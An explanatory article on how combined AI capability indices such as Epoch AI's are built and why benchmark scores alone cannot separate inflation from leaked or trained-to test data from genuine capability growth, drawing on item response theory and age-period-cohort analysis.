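# Separating benchmark inflation from genuine growth in AI capability

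## How many benchmarks are combined into one capability scale

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers and outside testers run it on an AI model and report a score, usually the percentage of tasks solved. No single benchmark stays useful for long, so researchers fit statistical models that combine scores from dozens of benchmarks into one capability number per AI model. They then use the yearly rise in that number among the best AI models of each period as their measure of how fast AI is improving.

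An AI model can score higher on a benchmark because it has become more capable or because its training data contained the test questions, and either cause can produce the same score. How the combined scale works determines whether a large collection of scores holds enough information to tell the two causes apart.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

Benchmarks saturate as the best AI models approach the maximum score, leaving little room to measure further improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says this usually takes one to three years. Benchmarks also cannot distinguish between models that are too weak to solve any of the problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it,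 although GPT-2 was much more capable.

Each benchmark therefore measures capability well only over a limited range, so tracking progress over a long period requires several of them. The scores below, which Epoch AI collected, come from GSM8K (school-level word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath.

| AI model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
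| Llama 2-70B (July 2023) | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| o1-mini, high setting (September 2024) | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5, high setting (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 can be compared here even though they share no benchmark, because GPT-4 has scores in the first and second columns and o1-mini has scores in the second and third. The comparison depends on the accuracy of those connecting scores, and an error in one of them also affects the capability estimates of AI models that were never tested on that benchmark.

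### The formula

Ho and colleagues turn this chain of overlaps into a statistical model. They predict the score of an AI model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, a single number used for every benchmark. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Far below that point scores are all close to 0%, and far above it they are all close to 100%, so differences in capability barely change the score. The slope determines how wide the range in between is, where scores do distinguish AI models. An AI model half a unit above the difficulty should score 62% if α = 1 and 88% if α = 4. A steep benchmark is typically one whose tasks are all about equally hard, since an AI model that can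 do one of them can do most of them.

The same formula is easier to handle when turned inside out. The logit of a score is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score, and it undoes σ:

logit(score) = α(C − D)

A score of 80%, for instance, has a logit of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. On a benchmark with slope 2, that puts the AI model 0.69 units above the benchmark's difficulty. The same gain in percentage points raises the logit more near 100% than near 50%. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, and a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5.

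The boldest assumption here is that one number can represent everything an AI model can do. Ho and colleagues say this is false and adopt it for simplicity. Even so, the fit accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors follow a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fall short. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things.

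The formula closely resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models long used in educational testing. Examiners use these models to explain each answer by the student's ability and the question's difficulty, which lets them compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as a single question, because question-by-question results are missing for many benchmarks. The roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, therefore enter the fit as one average score. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit without adding any information.

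It is unsettled whether item response theory suits AI data. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard estimation tools were developed for human exams, which have many test-takers and a moderate number of questions. AI benchmarks have few test-takers and very many questions, and the capabilities of AI models may come in clusters. Across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks, the classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the tools that did scale could give unreliable rankings when the set of AI models was small or its capabilities were far from normally distributed. Ho and colleagues avoid the problem of too many questions because they work with a few dozen benchmark averages, but the small and possibly clustered population of AI models is still a concern for them.

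### The measured growth rate

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own test runs, which use a consistent setup, and the rest come from outside sources whose setups vary. The researchers dropped AI models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and varying this cutoff made little difference. They then chose the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

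That search does not use release dates. The researchers plot the estimated capabilities against the dates only afterwards. Among frontier models, meaning those that set a new record when they came out, capability rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 (2.09) to GPT-5 (2.65). On a benchmark with slope 1, a year of such growth would raise a score from 50% to 63%.

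Epoch AI applies the same approach to continuously updated data and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and includes only AI models with at least four scores. In its latest trend analysis, which uses data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The trend for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year.

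Two models scored on both scales let us convert index points into the units used by Ho and colleagues. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the fit by Ho and colleagues puts them at 1.81 and 2.65. Twenty points therefore correspond to 0.84 units, and 14 points a year to about 0.59 units a year. The conversion is approximate because the two fits use different data, and the two growth rates also cover different periods.

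*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports the newest frontier result, a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, which is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Epoch AI's September trend line, extended to the same week, gives 168. At 14 points a year, the six-point difference equals about five months of growth, though some of it may come from a change of method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index, which attaches a probability distribution to each unknown and so gives better-founded ranges of uncertainty. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies a weakness in the new version. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so it has to be replaced with a slightly lower score when working on the logit scale. The choice of replacement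 matters because 99.9% has a logit of 6.9 and 99% has one of 4.6.

### Two harmless ambiguities

Even with perfect data, the formula would not give a unique set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Suppose an AI model has capability 2.6 and a benchmark has difficulty 2.0 and slope 3. The product α(C − D) is then 1.8, and the predicted score is 86%. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the difference at 0.6, so no prediction changes. This is called the shift ambiguity. There is also a rescaling ambiguity, because multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 gives 26, 20 and 0.3, for which the product is still 1.8.

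Shifting the scale leaves the growth rate unchanged. Rescaling multiplies the growth rate and every distance on the scale by the same factor, so the time the frontier needs to cover the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only by a shift and a rescaling. Epoch AI therefore warns that the absolute slope of a trend in the index means nothing by itself, while a relative change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress.

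Analysts remove the two ambiguities with a scale convention, which fixes two numbers to set an arbitrary zero and unit. Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI prices with its own capability scale, does the same with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The ECI uses its two reference AI models instead.

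Setting the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 is a scale convention. It chooses the scale's zero point and requires no assumption about whether scores are inflated. If every WinoGrande question had leaked and half the AI models had memorised the answers, the convention would still be legitimate, but it would do nothing to correct the distorted capability estimates. A scale convention is easily confused with an anchor, because both can be described as "fixing" a benchmark. An anchor is the assumption that scores on a particular trusted benchmark reflect only capability, and unlike a choice of units, it can be false.

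A quantity in a statistical model is unidentified if different values of it would fit any possible data equally well, and identified otherwise. In the formula above, the level of any one capability is unidentified until someone picks a zero, but the ratio of two distances between AI models is identified whatever the units. More data reduces imprecision but cannot make an unidentified quantity identified. For example, weighing a full jar of honey a thousand times gives a very precise total weight but doesn't show how much of it is honey. The interval of 0.45 to 0.67 around the growth rate reflects only imprecision, under a statistical model that does not account for distorted scores.

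### Inflation as a term in the model

Inflation is the part of an AI model's result on one benchmark that does not come from capability. The most obvious source is leakage, where the test questions, or close copies, end up in the training data and the AI model recalls answers it could not have worked out. A developer can also train an AI model heavily on the type of task a benchmark contains, without any leaked questions, and gain points that do not carry over to other work. Epoch AI acknowledges that this kind of optimisation leads its index to overestimate some AI models, and mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of it. Selective reporting also inflates results, because a developer who tries several configurations and publishes the best result benefits from luck.

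Developers have many opportunities to report scores selectively. In Zhu's dataset of 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, developers supplied 26% of the scores for their own AI models. That share was 40% on the ten benchmarks that link older AI models to newer ones and 19% on the others, so the scores most important to the long-run comparison are also the ones most often reported by an interested party. Epoch AI counters this problem with its own test runs and with independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. Researchers can also bias the scores slightly upward through their own selection. When Ho and colleagues found scores for the same AI model under several evaluation settings, they kept the highest.

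To make room for all this, the formula needs one more term:

logit(score) = α(C + I − D)

The inflation term I is in the same units as capability and can take a different value for every pair of AI model and benchmark. When all inflation terms are zero, the formula reduces to that of Ho and colleagues. An AI model with capability 2.0 should score 50% on a benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 2. With an inflation term of 0.3, it scores 65%, and an analyst who leaves the term out will estimate its capability from that benchmark as 2.3. At 0.55 units a year, that error equals more than six months of frontier progress.

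Scores scatter around their predictions for many reasons, and Zhu estimates the typical scatter at 0.449 on the logit scale, or about 11 percentage points for an AI model in the middle of the range. Scatter that is as often down as up tends to cancel over many scores, but inflation mostly raises scores. If inflation is larger for newer AI models, it makes the trend look too steep.

Inflation is harder to separate from specialisation, because the inflation term includes everything specific to one AI model on one benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might beat its prediction on SWE-bench Verified because it is a better programmer than its overall capability suggests. That surplus would reflect a real skill, but the formula would put it in the same term as a surplus from leaked questions. Calling the whole term inflation is therefore a judgement about what the benchmark is supposed to show.

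In educational testing, a similar problem is called differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when a question is easier or harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. For example, an arithmetic problem about cricket scores may be easier for pupils who know the game than for equally able pupils who do not. For AI models, the natural grouping is by release date. If a benchmark leaked in 2024, models trained afterwards will score higher on it than earlier models of the same capability.

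Zhu tested for this in a preregistered analysis of the ten benchmarks that link the generations. The preferred test could not be used on seven of them because they predate nearly every AI model in the data, leaving no earlier group for comparison. A second test covered nine, six of which showed DIF across release cohorts. Zhu calls this pattern consistent with leaked test data, but it does not establish that data leaked, because a cohort whose developers had shifted their focus to science or mathematics would produce a similar pattern without any leak.

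A DIF test compares AI models of equal ability, but ability can't be observed directly, so the test has to estimate it from scores, usually on the other benchmarks. The test can detect a benchmark that gives newer AI models an unusual advantage, but it would find nothing if every benchmark had become easier for them by the same amount.

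## Why the scores cannot separate inflation, capability and difficulty

This blind spot comes from the formula logit(score) = α(C + I − D), so a better DIF test would not remove it. The score depends on capability, inflation and difficulty only through C + I − D, so raising capability by 0.3 and lowering inflation by 0.3 leaves the predicted score unchanged. How much this matters for the growth rate depends on how inflation varies across AI models.

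### Inflation that is the same for every AI model

Suppose a benchmark's marking is too lenient, and every AI model gains equally from it. The benchmark then has a single inflation term, and the formula can be regrouped as

logit(score) = α(C − (D − I))

The scores depend on difficulty D and inflation I only through the difference D − I. A benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and inflation 0.3 produces the same scores as one with difficulty 1.7 and no inflation, so a researcher who leaves inflation out will estimate the difficulty as 1.7. Leaving it out does not change the estimated capabilities or growth rate. It affects only claims about the benchmark itself, such as how much harder it is than another.

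A benchmark can therefore be heavily inflated without distorting the measured growth rate, as long as the inflation is the same for every AI model. Most known sources of inflation, including leaks, vary between models and so do distort it.

### Inflation that differs between AI models

Now let the inflation term take a different value for every pair of AI model and benchmark. Let t be an AI model's release date in years, and start from any set of capabilities, inflation terms and difficulties that fits the scores. Pick a number κ, add κt to every capability and subtract κt from every inflation term. The sum inside the formula becomes

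(C + κt) + (I − κt) − D = C + I − D

Every predicted score is the same as before, on every benchmark and for any slopes, but the growth rate has changed by κ. Since κ can be any number, every growth rate fits the scores equally well, so the growth rate is unidentified.

The added amount also need not depend on the release date. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. Adding 2 to GPT-4's capability and subtracting 2 from each of its inflation terms would put it well ahead of GPT-5 without changing any predicted score. The scores therefore cannot determine the order of the AI models or the spacing between them.

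### Three AI models and three benchmarks

This hypothetical example has three AI models, released a year apart, and three benchmarks with slope 1. Public benchmark A comes out with the first model and public benchmark B with the second. The testers keep benchmark P's questions private. The table gives each result as a logit, with the percentage score in brackets.

| AI model | Public A | Public B | Private P |
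|---|---|---|---|
| First (year 0) | 0 (50%) | −1 (27%) | −0.5 (38%) |
| Second (year 1) | 0.8 (69%) | −0.5 (38%) | 0 (50%) |
| Third (year 2) | 1.6 (83%) | 0.3 (57%) | 0.5 (62%) |

A researcher who trusts P will conclude that capability grows by 0.5 a year, because the logits on P rise that fast. The logits on A rise by 0.8 a year, so the researcher will attribute the remaining 0.3 to inflation. B is consistent with this conclusion, since its logits rise by 0.5 in the year before its release and by 0.8 in the year after.

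A researcher who trusts A will conclude that capability grows by 0.8 a year and that P and B understate the capability of newer AI models. They could do so if the testers ran P and B with an outdated setup that held newer models back. Ho and colleagues warn that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and the computing power it may use. In the formula, an understated score has a negative inflation term.

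If the difficulties are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for P, both accounts fit the scores exactly, and so does a third account in which capability never grows. Each cell lists the values for the first, second and third AI models, in that order.

| Growth rate | Capabilities | Inflation on A | Inflation on B | Inflation on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0, 0.3, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 |
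| 0.8 | 0, 0.8, 1.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −0.3, −0.3 | 0, −0.3, −0.6 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.8, 1.6 | 0, 0.5, 1.3 | 0, 0.5, 1.0 |

The third AI model, for example, has a logit of 0.3 on B. All three accounts give this value: 1.0 + 0.3 − 1 in the first, 1.6 − 0.3 − 1 in the second, and 0 + 1.3 − 1 in the third.

Nobody would believe the account with no growth, but the reasons for rejecting it come from outside the table, such as work that newer AI models can do and older ones could not. The account with growth of 0.5 looks the most natural because its inflation begins when a benchmark becomes public and never affects the private one, but that reason is also a belief from outside the table, about how inflation behaves. Someone with good reason to think the setup for P and B was outdated could reject this account, and the nine scores would not settle the dispute.

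### Inflation that grows with a benchmark's age

It may seem that the proof succeeds only because it allows inflation to do anything at all. So consider a strict rule instead. From a benchmark's release onwards, inflation grows at a constant rate λ per year, and λ is the same for every benchmark. If r is the benchmark's release date, then

I = λ(t − r)

Let capability grow steadily too, at rate γ from a starting value C₀, so that C = C₀ + γt. A single unknown, λ, has now replaced all the separate inflation terms. Putting both expressions into the formula gives

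C + I − D = C₀ + (γ + λ)t − (D + λr)

After release, the scores depend only on the sum of the growth rate γ and the inflation rate λ. In the table, A and B both rise by 0.8 a year once they are public, which fixes γ + λ at 0.8. Growth of 0.5 with inflation of 0.3, growth of 0.8 with no inflation, and growth of 0.2 with inflation of 0.6 all fit these scores equally well.

The fit distorts difficulty as well, because it can recover only D + λr. With λ = 0.3, if one benchmark is released two years after another, the gap in difficulty between them will shift by 0.6 units, making the newer one look harder than it really is by comparison. The older benchmark has had two more years to accumulate inflation, so scores on the newer one look low beside it. Ho and colleagues find that capabilities and benchmark difficulties have both risen over time. If inflation grows with age, it accounts for part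 of each measured rise.

Social scientists know this as the age-period-cohort problem. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, review decades of attempts to solve it. In one of their examples, death rates from tuberculosis may depend on people's age, the calendar year (the period) and their year of birth (the cohort). Researchers would like to measure each influence separately, but none of the three can change while the other two stay constant, because age is the calendar year minus the year of birth.

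For benchmarks, the period is the AI model's release date, the cohort is the benchmark's release date, and the age is the gap between them. Inflation depends on age, capability on period and difficulty on cohort. Fosse and Winship show that all the combinations of the three trends that fit the scores equally well lie on a line, so one number is enough to specify each combination. For example, the predicted scores stay the same if the yearly inflation rate is 0.1 higher and the yearly rates at which capability grows and new benchmarks get harder are each 0.1 lower.

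The two obvious ways to collect data both mix inflation with another factor. Testing successive AI models on one benchmark measures capability growth and inflation together. Testing one AI model on old and new benchmarks holds capability constant, but the benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as age, so differences in the scores reflect both inflation and difficulty.

Small assumptions are dangerous because they can determine the result. In one tuberculosis study that Fosse and Winship cite, the researchers assumed that ages 5–9 and 10–14 had equal effects, which was enough to fix all three trends. Different equality assumptions of this kind fit the data identically but can imply very different trends. A researcher who assumed that inflation is the same on one-year-old and two-year-old benchmarks would likewise have set λ to zero and thereby fixed the growth rate.

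### Why more scores do not help

If inflation can vary freely from score to score, each score adds its own unknown, so the unknowns outnumber the scores however many AI models and benchmarks are added. The table has nine scores, but even with all the slopes known, the formula has 15 unknowns: three capabilities, three difficulties and nine inflation terms. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores with 253 free parameters, using a formula without inflation terms. Including an inflation term for each score would add 1,324 parameters.

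Under the strict rule there is only one extra unknown, but more scores cannot determine it because the three dates always obey the same equation. A new AI model brings a new value of t, and a new benchmark brings a new value of r, but the age is still t − r. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) gives the general form of the argument. In its example, nine columns of numbers describe people's age, period and cohort, but one column can always be calculated from the other eight, so infinitely many solutions fit the data identically. Including more people would add rows to the table, but one column would still be redundant.

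Changing the reference benchmark cannot reveal inflation either, because that benchmark's scores enter the fit in the same way whether or not they are inflated. When Ho and colleagues replaced WinoGrande with other benchmarks, the estimated capabilities changed very little, but this check varied only the scale convention.

### What the scores do identify

Some conclusions about inflation hold on every account. In the table, the logit on A rises by 1.6 over the two years and the logit on P rises by 1.0. The same AI models took both benchmarks, so their capability gain is part of both rises and cancels in the subtraction, and the difficulties cancel because they are constant. The remaining 0.6 is the amount by which inflation grew more on A than on P:

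(rise on A) − (rise on P) = (change in inflation on A) − (change in inflation on P)

The difference between the third AI model's inflation terms is 0.6 in all three accounts: 0.6 − 0 with growth of 0.5, 0 − (−0.6) with growth of 0.8, and 1.6 − 1.0 without growth. Each individual term varies from account to account. If the slopes are not 1, each rise has to be divided by its benchmark's slope first.

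Such a contrast means that A and P cannot both be clean, but it does not show which one is not clean. A contrast of zero is even less informative about the growth rate, because two clean benchmarks would produce it, and so would two benchmarks whose inflation grew by 0.3 a year.

A large dataset can show convincingly that some benchmarks have inflated more than others, but it does not make the growth rate any less uncertain. Zhu's estimate of the typical scatter, 0.449 on the logit scale, implies that a contrast calculated from four single scores has a standard error of about 0.9, which is too large to detect a difference of 0.6. Averaging over nine benchmarks like A and nine like P would reduce the standard error to 0.3 if the scatter is independent.

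Ho and colleagues also tested for benchmark gaming by comparing two groups of benchmarks. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight AI developers had publicly reported a score on it, and they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the groups similar in difficulty. They estimated capabilities separately from nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others. The optimized-for group gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, or about two and a half months of frontier growth, but the difference was not statistically significant (average p-value 0.22). This is mild evidence that developers' attention does not distort scores much more on one group than on the other. However, the comparison would miss inflation common to both groups. It would also miss a bonus that all AI models share on the optimized-for benchmarks, because that bonus would lower the benchmarks' estimated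 difficulty instead of raising the models' estimated capabilities.

Forecasts of scores are also identified. Fosse and Winship note that linear extrapolations are the same whichever solution a researcher picks. If every trend in the table continues for another year, a fourth AI model will have logits of 2.4 on A, 1.1 on B and 1.0 on P, or scores of 92%, 75% and 73%. The accounts with growth of 0.5 and 0.8 both predict these numbers. Predicting benchmark scores accurately is therefore no evidence that a researcher has the growth rate right.

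The age-period-cohort problem affects only straight-line trends. Fosse and Winship explain that bends in a trend can be identified, which matters for claims that AI progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues find that frontier growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in spring 2024, a factor of 1.95. If steady inflation contributed 0.2 a year throughout, genuine growth rose from 0.152 to 0.489. The increase is 0.337 either way, but the factor becomes 3.2 instead of 1.95. Even the increase holds only if inflation depends solely on a benchmark's age. If developers began training harder for all benchmarks in 2024, inflation could explain part or all of the bend.

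### The same proof in educational testing

Researchers in educational testing, who have to separate DIF from real differences in ability, met this problem long before anyone tested language models. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, set out the proof for a test with two groups. In their formula, the logit of a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly is

aθ + d + δ

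Here θ is the pupil's ability, a is the question's slope and d sets how easy the question is. The term δ is the question's DIF, which is zero for the reference group.

Adding a constant c to the ability of everyone in the second group and subtracting a × c from that group's δ on every question leaves the logits unchanged. The pupils' answers are therefore equally compatible with a second group that is more able and with one that has the same ability as the first but finds every question easier for other reasons. The proof for benchmarks is the same, with AI models released in different years in place of the groups and κt in place of c.

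A single question known to be free of DIF would remove the ambiguity, because its δ would have to stay at zero and that rules out any shift. If the researcher anchors on a question that does have DIF, the calculation still produces a definite answer, but on the wrong scale. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions in which a badly chosen anchor makes the three fair ones look biased. They add that contrasts between pairs of questions remain identified, for the same reason that contrasts between benchmarks do.

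*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes applying the anchor method to language models. Leaderboards from different years often share some tasks, and the method would give those tasks identical parameters in both years, so that any rise in scores on them counts as a rise in ability. Treating a rise in scores this way is reasonable for an exam whose questions stay secret. But the paper notes that people who take the same test twice may remember the questions, so test designers have to change the content over time. A language model trained on the shared tasks has the same advantage, and the method would record it as ability.

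Jo and Wilson (2026) reach a parallel result in *Position*, which argues that every benchmark result rests on a theory of what capability is, usually an unstated one. An AI model may do better or worse on a question because of how the question is phrased, so they add a term for this effect to several standard formulas. They then have to assume that the effect averages zero over all natural phrasings of the question. Without that assumption, they write, "latent traits become unidentifiable", because the new term can absorb the properties of the question, the capability of the AI model, or both. Similarly, constant inflation in benchmark scores cannot be separated from difficulty, and varying inflation cannot be separated from capability.

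Jo and Wilson propose asking each question in many phrasings and averaging the results. This is sensible for the effects of wording, which can raise or lower a score. But inflation mostly raises scores, so there is little reason to expect averaging to cancel it out. Rephrasing might remove the advantage of an AI model that has memorised a question word for word, but not that of a model whose developer trained it on thousands of similar questions.

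### What a penalty or prior does

Statistical software will report a growth rate even when the scores do not identify one. A regularised fit adds a penalty for large parameter values and, among the fits that match the scores equally well, returns the one with the smallest penalty. A Bayesian fit uses a prior, a probability distribution that the researcher assigns to the unknowns before looking at the scores. In both cases, the researcher's choice of penalty or prior determines which growth rate the software reports.

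If the penalty for the nine scores in the table is the sum of the squared inflation terms, the exact fit with the smallest penalty has capability rising by the average of the rises on the three benchmarks. Those rises are 1.6, 1.3 and 1.0 over two years, so capability grows by 0.65 a year. A researcher who omits inflation and fits only capabilities and difficulties to the logits by least squares will also get 0.65, because the residuals from that fit equal the inflation terms. Omitting inflation therefore also assumes something, namely that for each AI model, overstated scores on some benchmarks offset understated scores on others.

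With this penalty, the result depends on which benchmarks are in the collection. Nine more benchmarks like A would raise the estimate to 0.76, and nine more like P would lower it to 0.54. Ho and colleagues tested their own growth estimate by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. The median stayed at 0.54, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64, so their estimate doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But random subsets share whatever inflation is typical of the whole collection, so their agreement doesn't show how large that inflation is.

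Priors have long determined the results of age-period-cohort research without researchers noticing. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (Matsumoto, 2023) tested whether three common priors could recover known trends from artificial data. Two of the priors, which pull every effect towards zero, succeeded in 4 of 13 cases. The third, which pulls neighbouring effects towards each other, succeeded in 10. In the failures, the estimated cohort trend was close to zero whatever its true value.

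This happens mainly because there are more cohorts than periods. Ten age groups observed in ten periods contain 19 birth cohorts, running from the oldest people in the first period to the youngest in the last. A prior that pulls every effect towards zero penalises the sum of the squared effects, and this sum is almost seven times as large for a steady trend across 19 cohorts as for the same trend across ten periods. The solution with the smallest penalty therefore flattens the cohort trend. Under the third prior, the penalty for the cohort trend is only twice that for the period trend, which explains its better record. Fosse and Winship point to the same problem in research on verbal ability, social trust, happiness and obesity, where multilevel models, a widely used method with priors of this kind, in effect assumed a flat cohort trend.

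Suppose a researcher added an inflation term for every score in the dataset of Ho and colleagues and penalised the squares of capabilities and inflation terms equally. The fit would favour capability because there are fewer capabilities than inflation terms. Each AI model has one capability and, on average, 7.4 scores, so explaining a rise shared by all benchmarks through inflation would incur about 7.4 times the penalty of explaining it through capability. If the slopes are 1, the fit with the smallest penalty attributes about 88% of the rise to capability. If the researcher lets the inflation terms spread twice as widely, the share falls to about 65%, even though the scores are the same.

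A Bayesian fit reports a range, but part of that range comes from the prior and remains however much data arrives. Suppose unlimited data has fixed γ + λ at 0.8. One researcher uses normal priors, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for growth, and a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for inflation. The resulting estimate of growth is 0.66. A colleague who uses the same means but is surer about growth than about inflation, and so swaps the two standard deviations, gets 0.54. Both report a 95% interval of about ±0.18, which no further benchmark scores can narrow.

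Researchers can still legitimately use priors, and may have good grounds for believing that inflation is small or that most benchmarks have none. Wallin and Huang discuss fits that make the second kind of assumption about test questions, that as few as possible have DIF, and stress that the pupils' answers alone cannot justify it. Likewise, benchmark scores alone cannot justify limits on the size or sign of inflation. Such limits would narrow the growth rate to a range, but not to a single value.

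### When inflation also changes the slope

Contamination can change the shape of a benchmark's curve. So far, we have considered only inflation that moves an AI model along the curve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how benchmarks lose their value. It assumes that the more a question has leaked, the less it distinguishes strong AI models from weak ones. Esposito and Zhang also expect easy questions to leak more often than hard ones.

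Suppose, for example, that every AI model has memorised 20% of a benchmark's questions and has to work out the rest. Two models that would have scored 50% and 73% now score 60% and 78%, and the gap between them on the logit scale shrinks from 1 to 0.89. Two much weaker models that would have scored 5% and 12% now score 24% and 30%, and their gap shrinks from 1 to 0.29. The leak raises all four scores, but it raises the weaker models' scores more and flattens the lower part of the curve.

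Real benchmarks show some sign of this. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) fits a version of item response theory with an extra parameter for guessing, the chance that even a very weak AI model answers a question correctly. Across 11 benchmarks, this parameter is unusually high for a considerable number of questions. The paper treats these high values as a warning of contamination, since a memorised answer looks much like a lucky guess. But a question that is easy to guess for some other reason would also have a high value, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

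If slopes can differ between generations of AI models, there is a second ambiguity. Wallin and Huang show that the abilities within a group can then be multiplied by any factor, as long as the slopes for that group are divided by the same factor. Suppose the scores of two recent AI models differ by 0.5 on the logit scale. Their abilities are 0.5 units apart if the benchmark's slope is 1 for their generation, and 0.25 units apart if it is 2.

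This rescaling applies to each generation separately, unlike the harmless rescaling of the whole scale. A researcher could stretch the distances between AI models from 2025 and leave those from 2023 alone. Bends in the capability trend would then be unidentified too, although they are identified as long as inflation depends only on age and slopes stay fixed. To repair this, an anchor would need to guarantee that a trusted benchmark has kept its slope as well as its difficulty from one generation to the next.

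## Assuming that a private test set is clean

Benchmark scores alone cannot determine how fast AI capability is growing, so a researcher has to add an assumption. The most intuitive one is that scores are not inflated on a benchmark whose questions have stayed secret.

Public benchmarks are hard to trust because models may have seen the answers in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four base models, which are AI models before the training that turns them into assistants. After answering a question from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other HumanEval problems with their solutions, and over many runs it reproduced 96% of the set. It had the highest average of the four on 20 public benchmarks, but the lowest once the researchers gave no credit for questions it had reproduced. That correction is harsh, because the model could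 probably have solved some of those questions unaided, but it shows how much leaked answers can raise a public score.

### What the assumption fixes

Call the private benchmark P. The anchor is

I = 0 for every AI model on P

The formula for P then has no inflation term, and in a comparison of two AI models released T years apart the difficulty cancels too:

growth rate = (rise in logit on P) / (αT)

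Setting P's slope to 1 defines the unit of the scale, so capability rises by exactly as much as the logit on P. In the earlier table of three AI models and three benchmarks, the anchor therefore leaves only the account with growth of 0.5 a year. That growth rate depends only on P, but the account's figure of 0.3 a year for inflation on A also depends on A's slope being 1. If A's slope were unknown, a slope of 1.6 with no inflation could also explain the rise of 0.8 a year on A.

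The anchor helps only with AI models that have been tested on P. If a fourth AI model has scores only on A and B, the testers still can't separate its capability from its inflation. If they wrote P in 2025 and can no longer run the AI models from 2022, they also can't identify growth between those years.

The assumption is stronger than it needs to be. Equal inflation for every AI model on P would leave the growth rate correct, and the damage comes from inflation with a trend. Suppose that inflation on P rises by 0.1 a year without anyone knowing. The logits on P still rise by 0.5 a year, but now

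0.5 = γ + 0.1

True growth γ is 0.4, so the estimate is too high by 0.1, or a quarter of the true rate. The researcher will also estimate inflation on A at 0.3 a year instead of 0.4. In general, the error in the growth rate equals the yearly change in inflation on the anchor benchmark, and the researcher cannot detect it from scores on other benchmarks.

Relying on one benchmark also reduces precision. With the typical scatter Zhu estimated, a growth rate calculated from two scores on P, taken two years apart, has a standard error of about 0.32 a year. Testing more AI models on P reduces this error but does not correct for a trend in P's inflation.

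### Who has seen the questions

FrontierMath is one of the best-known private benchmarks, but OpenAI has access to many of its questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it receives only the problem statements. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. In a discussion titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that a verbal agreement prohibits using the material to train AI models.

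Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives later and more exact counts. In Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, OpenAI had all 290 problems and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, a smaller set of research-level problems, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI held out the rest, so readers can compare how OpenAI's models do on the shared and held-out parts. The GPT-5 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and count problems that the model solved in at least one of two runs.

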